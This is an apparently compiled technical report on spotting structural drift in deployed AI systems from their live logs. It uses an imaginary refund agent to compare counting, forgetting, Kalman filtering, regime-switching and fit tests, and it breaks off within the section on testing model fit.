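# Detecting structural drift in deployed AI systems from live logs

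## What can change in a deployed system, and what its logs record

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the prompts, tools, serving software and settings through which people use it. Its operator wants to know how often it fails. Tests before launch measure this only under test conditions, so operators keep a running estimate and update it from the live log, the record of real sessions. Updating works when only the failure rate has changed. It can leave the estimate wrong when the system starts to fail along a path missing from the model used to produce the estimate. This report calls such a change structural drift. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and described best practice, validated methods and even the vocabulary for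 monitoring after launch as nascent.

An imaginary online shop uses a support agent to handle refunds. A large language model reads the customer's message and a prompt that contains the shop's refund policy, and calls a tool to look up the order. It then pays the refund through a second tool, refuses it, or passes the case to an employee. A session fails when the customer receives a different amount from the one the policy prescribes.

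### The parts that can change

Ordinary software changes when somebody edits the code. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, lists code, model and data as the three axes along which a machine-learning system can change. A finer division is more useful for the refund agent.

The shop rents its model from a vendor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the vendor trains the model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training sets), evaluates it and deploys it. Between releases the model learns nothing from its users. It may receive earlier chats or documents as text, but these don't change its weights. The vendor can, however, alter the model without renaming it, so the shop cannot infer from an unchanged name that the weights are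 the same. As Zhang and Esposito (2026) write in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an AI job interviewer in production, "A fixed name is not a snapshot". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that such changes are often mixed, with fewer fabricated statements but more refusals, for example. A refund agent that overpays less often but wrongly refuses more often could have the same overall failure rate as before.

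Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, and the most obvious cause is a change to the prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around its models. One added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and re-ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Another change lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the last introduced a caching bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle. Anthropic found that its API and inference layer were unaffected. A shop manager who adds "keep replies short" to the refund agent's prompt runs the same kind of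 risk, because the agent may stop asking when the parcel arrived.

Serving software, which runs the model on the vendor's machines, is even less visible. In 2025, faults in request routing, server configuration and a compiler degraded the answers of several Claude models, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Responses can also change when nothing is broken. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size (how many requests a server processes together), the number of graphics processors and their version can all alter a model's responses, because small rounding differences in early words cascade into different chains of reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers from commercial interfaces vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which a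 model should always pick its most probable next word. The main reason, according to a passage from the post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that batch size varies with server load.

Two different answers to the same refund request are weak evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) treat each response as one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the model, the prompt and the configuration. They estimate that distribution by running the same task many times, using a fresh session for each run. On this view, the agent's behaviour has changed when the distribution has changed, and a single odd reply can occur without any change.

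Tools can also introduce errors. If the courier's tracking service starts returning dates with the day and month reversed, the agent counts the 30-day return window from the wrong day, and every later step is correct given that date. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes this pattern in production agents, in which an early error propagates and each further step adds evidence that makes the output look coherent. Users also change. A winter sale brings more returns of gifts and broken goods, and word of a generous refund policy may attract people who invent claims.

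### What the log holds and what it lacks

The refund agent's log contains the customer's message, the order data, each tool call, the reply and any error codes. Ideally, each entry would also record which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use. Many logs omit this. Zhang and Esposito rebuilt their agent's history of changes from its code repository, so the history left out any configuration stored elsewhere. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure. In the shop's case, the payment provider may hold part of the record. Privacy rules also restrict access to logs. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's own controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported.

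The largest gap in the log is whether the agent's action was right. The log records immediately that the agent paid £40, but someone has to check whether that was the right amount, and for most sessions nobody does. Statisticians call the result of that check a label, and Rao and colleagues cite research that finds labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

In the interviewing study, trainers signed off half of a batch's scores only about seven days or more after the interviews. Zhang and Esposito therefore use two dates, the interview date for the state of the agent and the sign-off date for when anybody could have known about it. An operator who merges the two will date a fault too late. In the refund case, the labels that arrive early are also not a representative sample of all labels. A customer whom the agent wrongly refused writes back the same afternoon,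 whereas an overpayment surfaces in the month-end audit, if at all. Last week's failures will therefore look like wrong refusals, whatever the actual mix.

Operators fill the gap with proxies, signals that accompany failure without being failure. Complaints are the obvious one. Zhang and Esposito write the number of complaints in a week as

C = π × V × φ + noise,

where V is the number of sessions, φ the probability that a session fails, and π the probability that a user who met a failure reports it. The trouble is π. With 10,000 sessions a week, 90 complaints would fit a failure rate of 3.6% if a quarter of affected customers complain, and a failure rate of 6% if only 15% do. Dividing by complaints about something unrelated, such as late parcels, removes disturbances common to both, for instance a more prominent complaint button. It does not help if a different kind of customer has arrived,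 which is why the two economists claim only that complaints can indicate a direction, and then only while π is stable. Surveys have a similar weakness: one workshop participant expected pop-up questions to draw answers only from unhappy people. For refunds the bias has a definite sign, since few customers complain of receiving too much money.

Retries, where the customer asks again, come faster than complaints, but customers may retry because the agent failed or because they are impatient. The closest substitute for a label is a score that employees or another language model give to each session in a sample. Scores are slower and more expensive to collect than proxies such as retries, and each one depends on how strict the judge is as well as how good the agent is.

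### Covariate, label and concept shift

X is what the operator can observe about a session, and Y is the session's outcome, with Y = 1 for a failure. P(X) is the distribution of these observations, P(Y) is the overall frequency of each outcome, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the observation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes the main types of shift by which of these distributions change.

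Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose X is the type of request, and the shop receives only plain returns and damaged-goods claims. After the winter sale, the share of damaged-goods claims rises from 20% to 50%. The agent handles each type as well as before, but more of its work is now difficult.

Under concept shift, the relation between X and Y changes. For example, the shop's management starts requiring a photograph for damaged-goods claims, but nobody updates the prompt. The same customers send the same messages, but answers that were right in May are wrong in June. The following comparison of the two cases uses invented figures.

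| | Before | After covariate shift | After concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of damaged-goods claims | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Failure rate, plain returns | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate, damaged-goods claims | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Overall failure rate | 3.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The overall rate shows the same rise in both cases, so an operator who tracks only that rate can't tell them apart, even though they need very different remedies. Tracking only the incoming requests would miss the concept shift.

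Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the distribution of observations given the outcome, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. In an epidemic more people are ill, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. In the refund log, the failure is the disease and the retry is a symptom. Let X now record whether the customer asked again, and suppose that 60% of failed sessions and 10% of successful ones lead to a retry. If the failure rate rises from 3.6% to 6.0% and those two percentages hold, the probability that a session with a retry has failed rises from 18% to 28%. P(Y|X) has changed even though customers react to failure in the same way. This is why González and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change.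 The example also shows how weak a proxy can be, because the failure rate rises by two thirds while the share of sessions with a retry rises only from 11.8% to 13.0%.

The type of shift depends on what the operator chooses as X. The photograph rule is a concept shift if X is the type of request, but it can appear as a label shift if X is the retry.

Terminology varies widely between papers. González and colleagues call it "somewhat confusing" and list half a dozen other names for label shift, which they call prior probability shift. Here, concept shift means a change in the relation between input and outcome, whether or not the inputs also change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines it more narrowly, requiring P(X) to stay the same when the inputs cause the outcome. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* defines "concept drift" more broadly,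 as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

### Parameters and structure

To turn a log into an estimate, the operator needs a reliability model, which is a statistical description of how sessions succeed and fail. The simplest model has one number, the overall failure rate. A richer one has a failure rate for each type of request. A still richer one is a chain of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. For example, the agent might read the request, find the order, decide, pay and close the session. The probabilities are the model's parameters. Its structure is everything the operator fixed before estimating them, such as which states exist, which can follow which, and what each probability may depend on.

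In this report, "parameter updating" means re-estimating the numbers in the operator's reliability model while its variables and relations stay fixed. Customers notice no difference when the shop's analyst replaces 3.6% with 6.0%. The term can also mean updating the deployed model itself, which O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter from a book on machine-learning systems, recommends doing continually as the answer to shifting data. This report calls that retraining.

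Structural drift is a change after which the current reliability model cannot describe the log with any parameter values. Suppose the payment tool starts to time out after it has sent a refund. The agent receives an error and pays again, so the customer gets two refunds. The chain above has no path from payment back to payment, so it allows only one payment per session. Re-estimating the chain may raise the failure probability at the payment step, but no choice of probabilities makes it produce a double refund. A new dependence between sessions is also structural drift. If sessions start to share a cache of order data, one stale entry causes a run of sessions to fail, and a model that assumes independent sessions cannot reproduce these clusters at any failure rate.

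Concept shift is therefore different from structural drift. The jump from 10% to 22% on damaged-goods claims is a concept shift, but a model with one rate per request type can fit it by changing one number. By contrast, a change in the inputs alone can require a new model structure. If the shop starts to sell subscriptions, a model with two request types has no category for subscription requests, even if the agent would have handled them equally well a year earlier.

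The phrase "structural drift" has no settled technical meaning, and sources use "structure" in different senses. *Drift Estimation with Graphical Models* (2021) places drift in the hidden structure that generates the data and tries to measure it independently of any predictor in use. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) means the structure of the task, which it says ordinary work on concept drift wrongly takes as given. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative means the mechanisms inside a neural network. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) comes closest to the sense used here. It defines drift relative to a class of models, and drift is strong when no single model in the class performs well both before and after the change. The definition used here is stricter, because it requires every model in the class to fail on the new period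 taken alone. The jump to 22% would count as strong drift if no single failure rate fit both periods, but it would not be structural drift, because the updated rate fits the new period well.

No reliability model matches a real log exactly, so in practice "no parameter values describe the log" means that the best values now fit clearly worse than the best values did before the change. Structural drift is also always relative to the model the operator uses. If an analyst adds a "paid twice" state in advance, next month's double refunds count as an ordinary change of parameter. But the analyst must then estimate one more probability from the same log, for an event that may never have occurred in it.

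## Updating estimates from logs, and what a structural change does to them

An operator who re-estimates a failure rate must decide how much weight to give old sessions. Discarding them makes the estimate less precise if the rate has stayed the same, but keeping them biases the estimate towards the old rate if it has changed. Counting, forgetting and the local-level model weight old sessions differently, but all three take the structure of the reliability model as given.

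The examples below use invented figures, and "session" in them means a labeled session. If the shop checks 500 sessions a week, 1,000 more sessions take two weeks to arrive, plus the time the checking takes.

### Counting failures

Beta-binomial counting starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the operator thought about the failure rate before the log arrived. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose two positive numbers act like a failures and b successes observed in advance. After k failures in n sessions, Bayes' rule gives a new distribution, the posterior:

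Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k) / (a + b + n).

Updating therefore only requires addition. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) works through an example for one link between two agents, this time with successes counted in the first parameter. The prior is Beta(1.4, 0.6), with a mean of 0.70. Two successes raise the mean to 0.85, a failure then lowers it to 0.68, and another success raises it to 0.73. The failure moves the estimate by 17 percentage points because there are so few observations, whereas one more failure would move an estimate based on 10,000 refund sessions by about 0.01 points.

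The prior matters while data are scarce. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) keeps a Beta posterior for each skill of a language-model agent in each kind of situation, and retires a skill when failures dominate and its estimated success probability is below 0.45. According to the paper, the raw success rate does better when the true reliability is extremely close to 0 or 1 and the prior fits poorly. A refund agent is close to that case. With the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), 20 sessions without a failure still give an estimated failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) suggests building the prior from records of similar cases. In its advertising example, past data lead to the prior Beta(1, 100), which virtually rules out click rates above 5%.

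After 10,000 sessions the prior hardly affects the estimate, but the older sessions in the log can make it wrong. Suppose the refund agent has failed in 200 of 10,000 sessions, so the estimate is 2.0%. The failure rate then jumps to 6%, and about 60 of the next 1,000 sessions fail. Plain counting now gives 261/11,002, or about 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 2.7%. The true rate is some 25 standard deviations above the estimate. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) warns that naive Bayesian updating in a changing environment may "converge confidently to the wrong parameter value". The estimate reaches 4%, halfway to the true rate, only after 10,000 sessions at the new rate, when there are as many new sessions as old ones.

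### Forgetting old sessions

Exponential forgetting multiplies the old counts by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new session. If F is the discounted number of failures, N the discounted number of sessions, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

F ← γF + y, N ← γN + 1, estimate = F / N.

A session that is j sessions old has weight γ^j. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.999 corresponds to a memory of about 1,000 sessions. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) uses the same discounted average. A thousand sessions after the jump from 2% to 6%, the older sessions still hold 0.999^1000, or 0.37, of the total weight, so the estimate is 0.37 × 2% + 0.63 × 6%, about 4.5%.

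| Sessions since the jump from 2% to 6% | Plain counting | Forgetting, factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The figures are expected values, and real estimates scatter around them. Discounting older sessions increases this scatter. When the true rate stays at 2%, plain counting over 10,000 sessions has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The discounted estimate has a standard error of 0.31 points, however long the rate stays steady, so it moves between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. A smaller γ makes the estimate react sooner but fluctuate more.

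Several methods reduce the influence of old data. The *Tutorial* describes a sliding window, which ignores everything older than a fixed number of periods, and a form of discounting that pulls the Beta counts back towards the prior. If no labels arrive for a while, discounting returns the estimate to the prior, and its uncertainty grows accordingly. This is sensible for a shop that stops checking refunds over Christmas, because the agent may have changed by January.

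Gulati, Wang and Au (2026), in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, measured how much reward a policy loses by being quick to discount old data. They studied bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown success rates. Each option had two Beta estimates, one based on its full history and one whose counts were multiplied by 0.995 each round, giving it a memory of about 200 rounds. In 1,820 simulated environments where nothing changed, a policy that used only the full history earned on average 0.0116 less reward per round than always choosing the best option. A policy that shifted weight to the short memory as soon as recent results disagreed with the long history earned 0.0294 less, a loss about two and a half times as large.

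Forgetting did not reliably help in changing environments either. Across 16,380 changing environments, immediate adaptation lost 0.0540 per round and using the full history lost 0.0494. In 4,500 separate runs on environments from the literature, immediate adaptation lost 0.1414 and using the full history lost 0.2157. Gulati and his co-authors therefore let the short memory influence choices only after a statistical alarm. That policy lost 0.0390 on the larger set, less than either alternative. On the literature set it lost 0.1530, more than immediate adaptation, because waiting for evidence did more harm than good. An operator who does not know how often the system changes cannot tell in advance which of these results applies.

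### The local-level model

Forgetting leaves open where the factor should come from. The local-level model derives it from an assumption about how fast the failure rate moves. Let y be the observed failure share in a batch of sessions, say one week's checked refunds, and let θ be the true rate in that week. The model assumes

y = θ + noise with variance R,
θ = last week's θ + a random step with variance Q.

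The Kalman filter computes the estimate m and its variance P from one batch to the next:

1. Add the step variance to the old uncertainty: P⁻ = P + Q.
2. Compute the gain, which is the share of the surprise to accept: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R).
3. Move the estimate: m ← m + K(y − m).
4. Reduce the uncertainty: P ← (1 − K)P⁻.

The noise variance R follows from the batch size and the rate. For 500 sessions at a rate of 2%, it is 0.02 × 0.98 / 500, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. The operator has to assume or estimate Q, the variance of the weekly change in the true rate. If that rate typically moves by 0.32 percentage points a week, the gain settles at about 0.397. After the jump from 2% to 6%, with R held fixed, the estimate rises to 3.6% in the first week, 4.5% in the second and 5.1% in the third, almost the same path as forgetting with a factor of 0.999 per session. *An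 Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) notes that, under a simple model of a drifting mean, proper Bayesian updating resembles an exponential moving average.

Counting is a form of static updating, which Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, write as the special case in which the added variance, Q, is zero. The gain then shrinks with every batch until new data barely change the estimate. The local-level model keeps the gain above zero because it assumes that the rate keeps changing.

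The model has two practical advantages over a fixed factor. Its gain falls when a batch is small. For example, in a week with 100 checked sessions, the gain would be 0.12 instead of 0.397. P also grows by Q in every week without labels, so the operator can see how quickly an old estimate becomes uncertain. Zhang and Esposito estimated that, for their interviewing agent, the uncertainty would take about five weeks (range 1 to 21) to match the largest change they had seen at a software release.

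The assumption of many small steps suits gradual changes in an agent's customers better than a faulty release. A four-point jump is more than twelve times the typical weekly step in this example, and the filter at first treats most of it as noise. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) observes that most existing methods assume either abrupt changes or gradual drift. Methods for abrupt changes keep a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change, and start again from the prior when a change seems to have occurred. Duran-Martin and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method resets completely when the probability that the current period is continuing falls to a threshold, and otherwise pulls the estimate only partly back towards the prior. After a correctly timed reset, 1,000 sessions at the new rate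 would give an estimate near 6%, with a standard error of about 0.75 points. The timing depends on the alarm rules covered in a later section.

### A change that leaves the total at 2%

All the methods so far respond to changes in the overall failure rate, but important changes can leave that rate the same. Suppose 90% of the refund agent's requests are type A and fail 1% of the time, while 10% are type B and fail 11% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The vendor then alters the model, and the failure rate falls to 0.5% for type A but rises to 15.5% for type B. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%.

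An operator who tracks only a single failure rate sees an unusually stable agent. The 10,000 sessions before the change give a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, and another 10,000 sessions after the change narrow it to 1.8% to 2.2%. Forgetting older sessions doesn't reveal the change, because recent sessions also fail 2% of the time. For the same reason, the local-level model detects no change in the rate.

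Then type B grows to 30% of traffic, perhaps because the shop has started to sell furniture and more goods arrive damaged. The true failure rate is now 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 15.5% = 5%. The narrow interval around 2% did not account for the possibility of such a change, and plain counting adjusts slowly. After 1,000 sessions of the new traffic, its estimate is 2.1%.

Using a separate failure rate for each type would fix the problem here, provided the operator also keeps both rates current. The next table compares the forecasts an operator could have made just before the traffic changed, if told that type B was about to reach 30% of traffic.

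| Reliability model | Rate for type A | Rate for type B | Forecast at 30% type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Separate rates from before the vendor's change | 1% | 11% | 4% |
| Separate rates, plain counting over both periods | 0.75% | 13.25% | 4.5% |
| Separate rates from after the vendor's change | 0.5% | 15.5% | 5% |

Splitting the log improves the structure but leaves less data for each estimate. Type B accounts for only 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions after the vendor's change, so its rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the overall rate. Splitting further by product, language and account age would leave many groups with a handful of sessions. *Bayesian-Agent* uses a few compact categories for its skill estimates. An operator also has to choose a few categories, before knowing which will matter.

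### A failure that depends on an earlier step

Rates per type work in the last example because the outcome depends on the type of request. In other cases it depends on what happens during the session. For example, the refund agent's lookup tool times out in one session out of ten, and the agent tries again. At first, 2% of payments are wrong with or without a second lookup.

A new version of the tool then returns better order data on a first attempt but sometimes returns another customer's order on a second. Payments are now wrong in 1% of sessions with a single lookup and 11% of sessions with a repeated one. Since 10% of sessions repeat the lookup, the overall failure rate is still 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If both types of request need a second lookup equally often, each type also fails 2% of the time before and after the change, so the separate rates are correct but don't reveal the new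 fault. When the tool becomes slower and 40% of sessions need a second lookup, the failure rate rises to 5% for both types, and comparing the types doesn't reveal the cause.

Even the richer chain of states can fail to capture this. In an ordinary Markov chain, the probability of the next step depends only on the current state, so once the agent reaches the payment step, the number of earlier lookups has no effect on the prediction. If the chain were fitted to 10,000 sessions from after the tool's change, it would correctly reproduce 1,000 sessions with a repeated lookup and 200 with a wrong payment. But it would predict only 20 sessions with both, whereas the log would contain about 110. No choice of transition probabilities would match all three counts, so this is structural drift for the chain as well as for the separate rates.

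The analyst can fix this by splitting the payment state into "pay after one lookup" and "pay after a repeated lookup", each with its own failure probability. This is possible only if the log records the repeated lookup. The analyst also needs a reason to try this split, since the same log would allow splits by the time of day, the length of the customer's message or the number of earlier tool calls. One way to find a reason is to compare predicted with observed joint counts, such as 20 with 110. The next section describes such tests of fit.

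### Where a wrong model settles

In both examples the interval narrows even though the model is wrong, and a general result explains why. A model is misspecified when none of its parameter values reproduces the process that generates the data. As data accumulate, the estimate from such a model approaches the parameter value that comes closest, in a specific sense, to reproducing that process.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a model's distribution q,

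D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-likelihood under the truth exceeds the log-likelihood under the model. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and D(p‖q) generally differs from D(q‖p). For a true failure rate p and a model's rate q, the formula becomes

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

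In Bayesian updating, each observation multiplies the odds between two parameter values by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under those values. The log odds therefore change by the sum of the logs of these ratios, and the average log ratio approaches the difference between the two values' divergences. Suppose an operator considers only the rates 2% and 4%, and the true rate is 5%. The divergence is 0.0163 for 2% and 0.0012 for 4%, so each session adds on average 0.0151 to the log odds in favour of 4%. After 1,000 sessions the odds are typically more than three million to one, and the operator is almost certain of a false rate.

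Robert Berk described this limit in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended it to models with infinitely many parameters. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the distributions, among those the prior allows, that diverge least from the true one, and they characterised how fast it does so. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples showing that putting prior weight near the closest distribution is not enough to guarantee this result. Their main results assume independent observations from a single distribution, with only a preliminary extension to distributions that vary. A live log meets these assumptions only between changes, if at all.

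The best-fitting value for a model with a single failure rate is the overall share of failures, so the estimate for types A and B stays at 2% after the vendor's change. If the log records the type of each request, however, the model's divergence rises from 0.013 per session before the change to 0.027 after it. The best value is 2% both times, but it fits about twice as badly after the change, so the change is structural drift for the single-rate model.

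A narrow interval means that the operator knows the closest parameter value precisely, but it doesn't show how close that value is. The closest value also depends on the traffic. It moves from 2% to 5% when type B reaches 30%, without any further change in how the agent handles either type. A "2% failure rate" therefore describes the agent with last month's customers, not the agent alone.

In practice, misspecification often matters very little when the error is small and the period is short. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that an investor whose best available model is off by a small probability ε can keep a large share of a market for a time on the order of 1/ε² against a competitor who has learned the truth. After that, the losses dominate. A refund agent with millions of sessions a year would pass such a limit quickly, while an internal tool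 with 50 sessions a week might never reach it.

### How much one shift can cost

In the same paper, Easley and colleagues prove a result that holds even when the learner's candidates include the right answer. In their market, a Bayesian investor keeps a weight on each of a finite list of models and divides its wealth according to the probabilities they imply. The investor's gain in each round is the logarithm of the share it placed on the outcome that occurred. Regret is the shortfall in total gain compared with a benchmark computed with advance knowledge of which distribution applies in each round. After a single shift between two distributions on the investor's list, this regret can grow in proportion to the total number of rounds T.

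Their proof uses two outcomes. The first has probability 3/4 for the first two thirds of the T rounds and 1/4 for the last third. The investor considers only these two distributions, and the log odds between them depend only on how many more times one outcome has occurred than the other. At the shift, the first outcome leads by about T/3 occurrences. Its lead then shrinks by half an occurrence per round on average, to about T/6 at the end. The investor therefore favours the outdated distribution throughout the last third, and its regret grows linearly with T, exceeding T/23. This bound is loose, because an investor who remains almost certain of the old distribution loses about 0.18T.

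A long record of good performance makes an operator slower to recognise that it has ended. In the refund example, suppose the operator considers only failure rates of 2% and 6%, and the true rate is 2% for 10,000 sessions. Each session adds on average D(2%‖6%) = 0.0189 to the log odds in favour of 2%, or about 189 in total. When the rate jumps to 6%, each session subtracts on average D(6%‖2%) = 0.0267, so the operator needs about 7,000 sessions to consider the two rates equally probable again. If the rate had stayed at 2% for 20,000 sessions, this would have taken about 14,000.

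The repair that Easley and colleagues propose is small. After each ordinary Bayesian update at step t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

new weight = (Bayesian weight + 1/t²) / (1 + M/t²),

where M is the number of models on the list. The addition is too small to matter while a model still has a substantial weight, but it stops any weight from falling towards zero exponentially fast. In the refund example, the weight on 6% after 10,000 sessions would be no less than about one in a hundred million. That sounds negligible, but it limits the log odds to about 18, which sessions at the new rate cancel in about 700 sessions or fewer on average, instead of 7,000.

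With this rule, regret provably stays below a constant with high probability if nothing shifts. If the data come from n successive periods, each governed by a model on the list, regret grows at most in proportion to n log T. Both guarantees matter in the paper's market setting because an investor with even slowly growing regret eventually loses everything to a Bayesian with the right model. A shop with a poor failure estimate has no such competitor, but it still benefits from the faster recovery, and the rule takes almost no work to implement.

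The guarantee covers only models on the list. If the true distribution is missing, the posterior settles on the closest listed one, as described above, and regret again grows linearly. In the paper's fallback, the learner also runs a no-regret algorithm in parallel. This algorithm makes no assumption about how the data arise, and its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy tends to zero. If the Bayesian method falls behind it by more than a threshold that grows roughly with the square root of time, the learner switches to it permanently. If the right model is on the list, the chance of switching is at most 1/T. The worst-case regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

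An operator could copy this arrangement by scoring the reliability model's weekly forecasts against those of a simple discounted average. If the model's forecasts are consistently worse, something in its structure is probably wrong. The comparison wouldn't identify the fault, and in the example of types A and B it wouldn't show a problem while the overall rate stayed at 2%. The square-root guarantee also compares the method only with the best single strategy for the whole period, which is a weak standard if the agent changes every month.

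### Regime-switching models

A natural reply to these problems is to build change into the model. A regime-switching model lists several regimes, each with its own parameter values, and assumes that the agent moves between them at random. For every new session the operator updates the weight of each regime k:

new weight of k ∝ (probability of the observed outcome under k) × Σ (old weight of j) × (probability of a switch from j to k).

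The sum runs over all regimes j, including k itself. Only the switching probabilities distinguish this from ordinary Bayesian updating, and they have the same effect as adding 1/t². If the regimes have rates of 2% and 6% and the chance of switching is one in a thousand per session, the weight of the absent regime never falls much below one in a thousand. After a switch, about 260 sessions or fewer at the new rate are enough, on average, to cancel that disadvantage.

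Regime models can also reuse old estimates that discounting would lose. Nassar and colleagues object to simple discounting because many real environments return to earlier states. The winter sale, for example, brings damaged goods and invented claims every year. A discounted estimate of the failure rate has to be rebuilt each December, whereas a regime model can keep the rates from earlier years in a "sale" regime and return to it within days.

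In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) apply the idea to the reliability of deployed systems. In their model, an algorithm handles most cases and sends the riskiest ones to human experts, who can process only a limited number. The algorithm's reliability switches among a finite number of regimes at fixed rates, and in the worse regimes the same risk score means a higher expected cost of error. They simulated content moderation with ten cases a minute, five reviewers and two regimes. The bad regime doubled the cost of errors, began on average after 20 minutes of normal operation and lasted five minutes.

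They compared three policies for deciding which cases go to the reviewers. A fixed threshold had an average total cost of 58.4 and a severe error rate of 41%. A policy that adjusted the threshold to the length of the queue but ignored the regime reduced these to 27.0 and 4.7%. The optimal policy, which used both, reached 26.1 and 2.5%. Most of the reduction in total cost came from adjusting to the queue. Using the regime as well lowered the total cost by only another 3.5%, but it cut the severe error rate by almost half.

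Even this benefit is an upper limit on what a real operator would gain, because the simulated controller is given the switching rates and the current regime at every moment. A real operator has to infer the regime from labels that arrive late. In the refund example, recognising a switch takes up to a few hundred labelled sessions, and an episode as short as the simulated ones would be long over by then. Regime models are therefore more useful for conditions that last weeks or have a visible marker, such as a sale or an outage at the payment provider.

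A more fundamental limit is that the method assigns weight only to the rates on its list. If the failure rate rises to 15% and the list contains only 2% and 6%, the weight moves to 6% and stays there. The operator correctly learns that something is wrong but underestimates the failure rate by more than half. Adding more rates to the list would help, as would the run-length methods described earlier, which restart from a broad prior and can learn an unlisted rate. But both still assume the same variables and the same relations among them. A model cannot represent a double refund if none of its regimes has a path from payment back to payment. Similarly, the overall failure rate for types A and B is 2% both before and after the vendor's change, so a list of overall rates cannot reveal that change.

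## Testing whether the reliability model still fits

An operator can test a reliability model by comparing new sessions with the model's predictions. Each test below compares a different feature of the log and can miss a change that another detects easily.

### Scoring predictions made in advance

One approach is to score each session against a forecast made before it took place. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

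score = −ln P(outcome | earlier sessions).

If a model expects 2% of refund sessions to fail, a success scores 0.02 and a failure scores 3.91. The average score is 0.098 if 2% do fail, and rises to 0.254 if the failure rate rises to 6%. Each forecast must use only earlier sessions, because a model fitted to a session seems to predict that session better than it could have in advance.

A lower score does not always mean a better model. In the example of request types A and B, an operator with separate failure rates of 1% and 11% expects an average score of 0.085. After the vendor's change, the true rates are 0.5% and 15.5%, and the average falls to 0.074. The score improves even though the operator's rates are now wrong, because most requests are type A and their outcomes have become easier to predict. The operator should therefore compare the average score with the value expected under the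 model, and treat a gap in either direction as a sign that the model no longer fits.

Even then, the gap in this example is only about 2.3 standard errors after 10,000 sessions. Counting the failures of each type is far more sensitive. The old rates predict 90 failures of type A and 110 of type B, but the log would contain about 45 and 155. Both counts are more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

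### Comparing the log with simulated logs

A posterior predictive check extends this comparison to any feature of the log. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate a log of the same size, and computes a chosen statistic from it. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the statistic would vary if the model were right.

In the repeated-lookup example, an analyst could test the Markov chain by counting the sessions with both a repeated lookup and a wrong payment. About 95% of the simulated logs would contain between 11 and 30 such sessions, but the real log contains about 110, so the chain fails the test. It would pass if the analyst counted all wrong payments instead, because it reproduces their total.

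The check is lenient when the analyst fits and tests the model on the same sessions. For monitoring, it is better to fit the model to older sessions and use it to simulate the newer ones.

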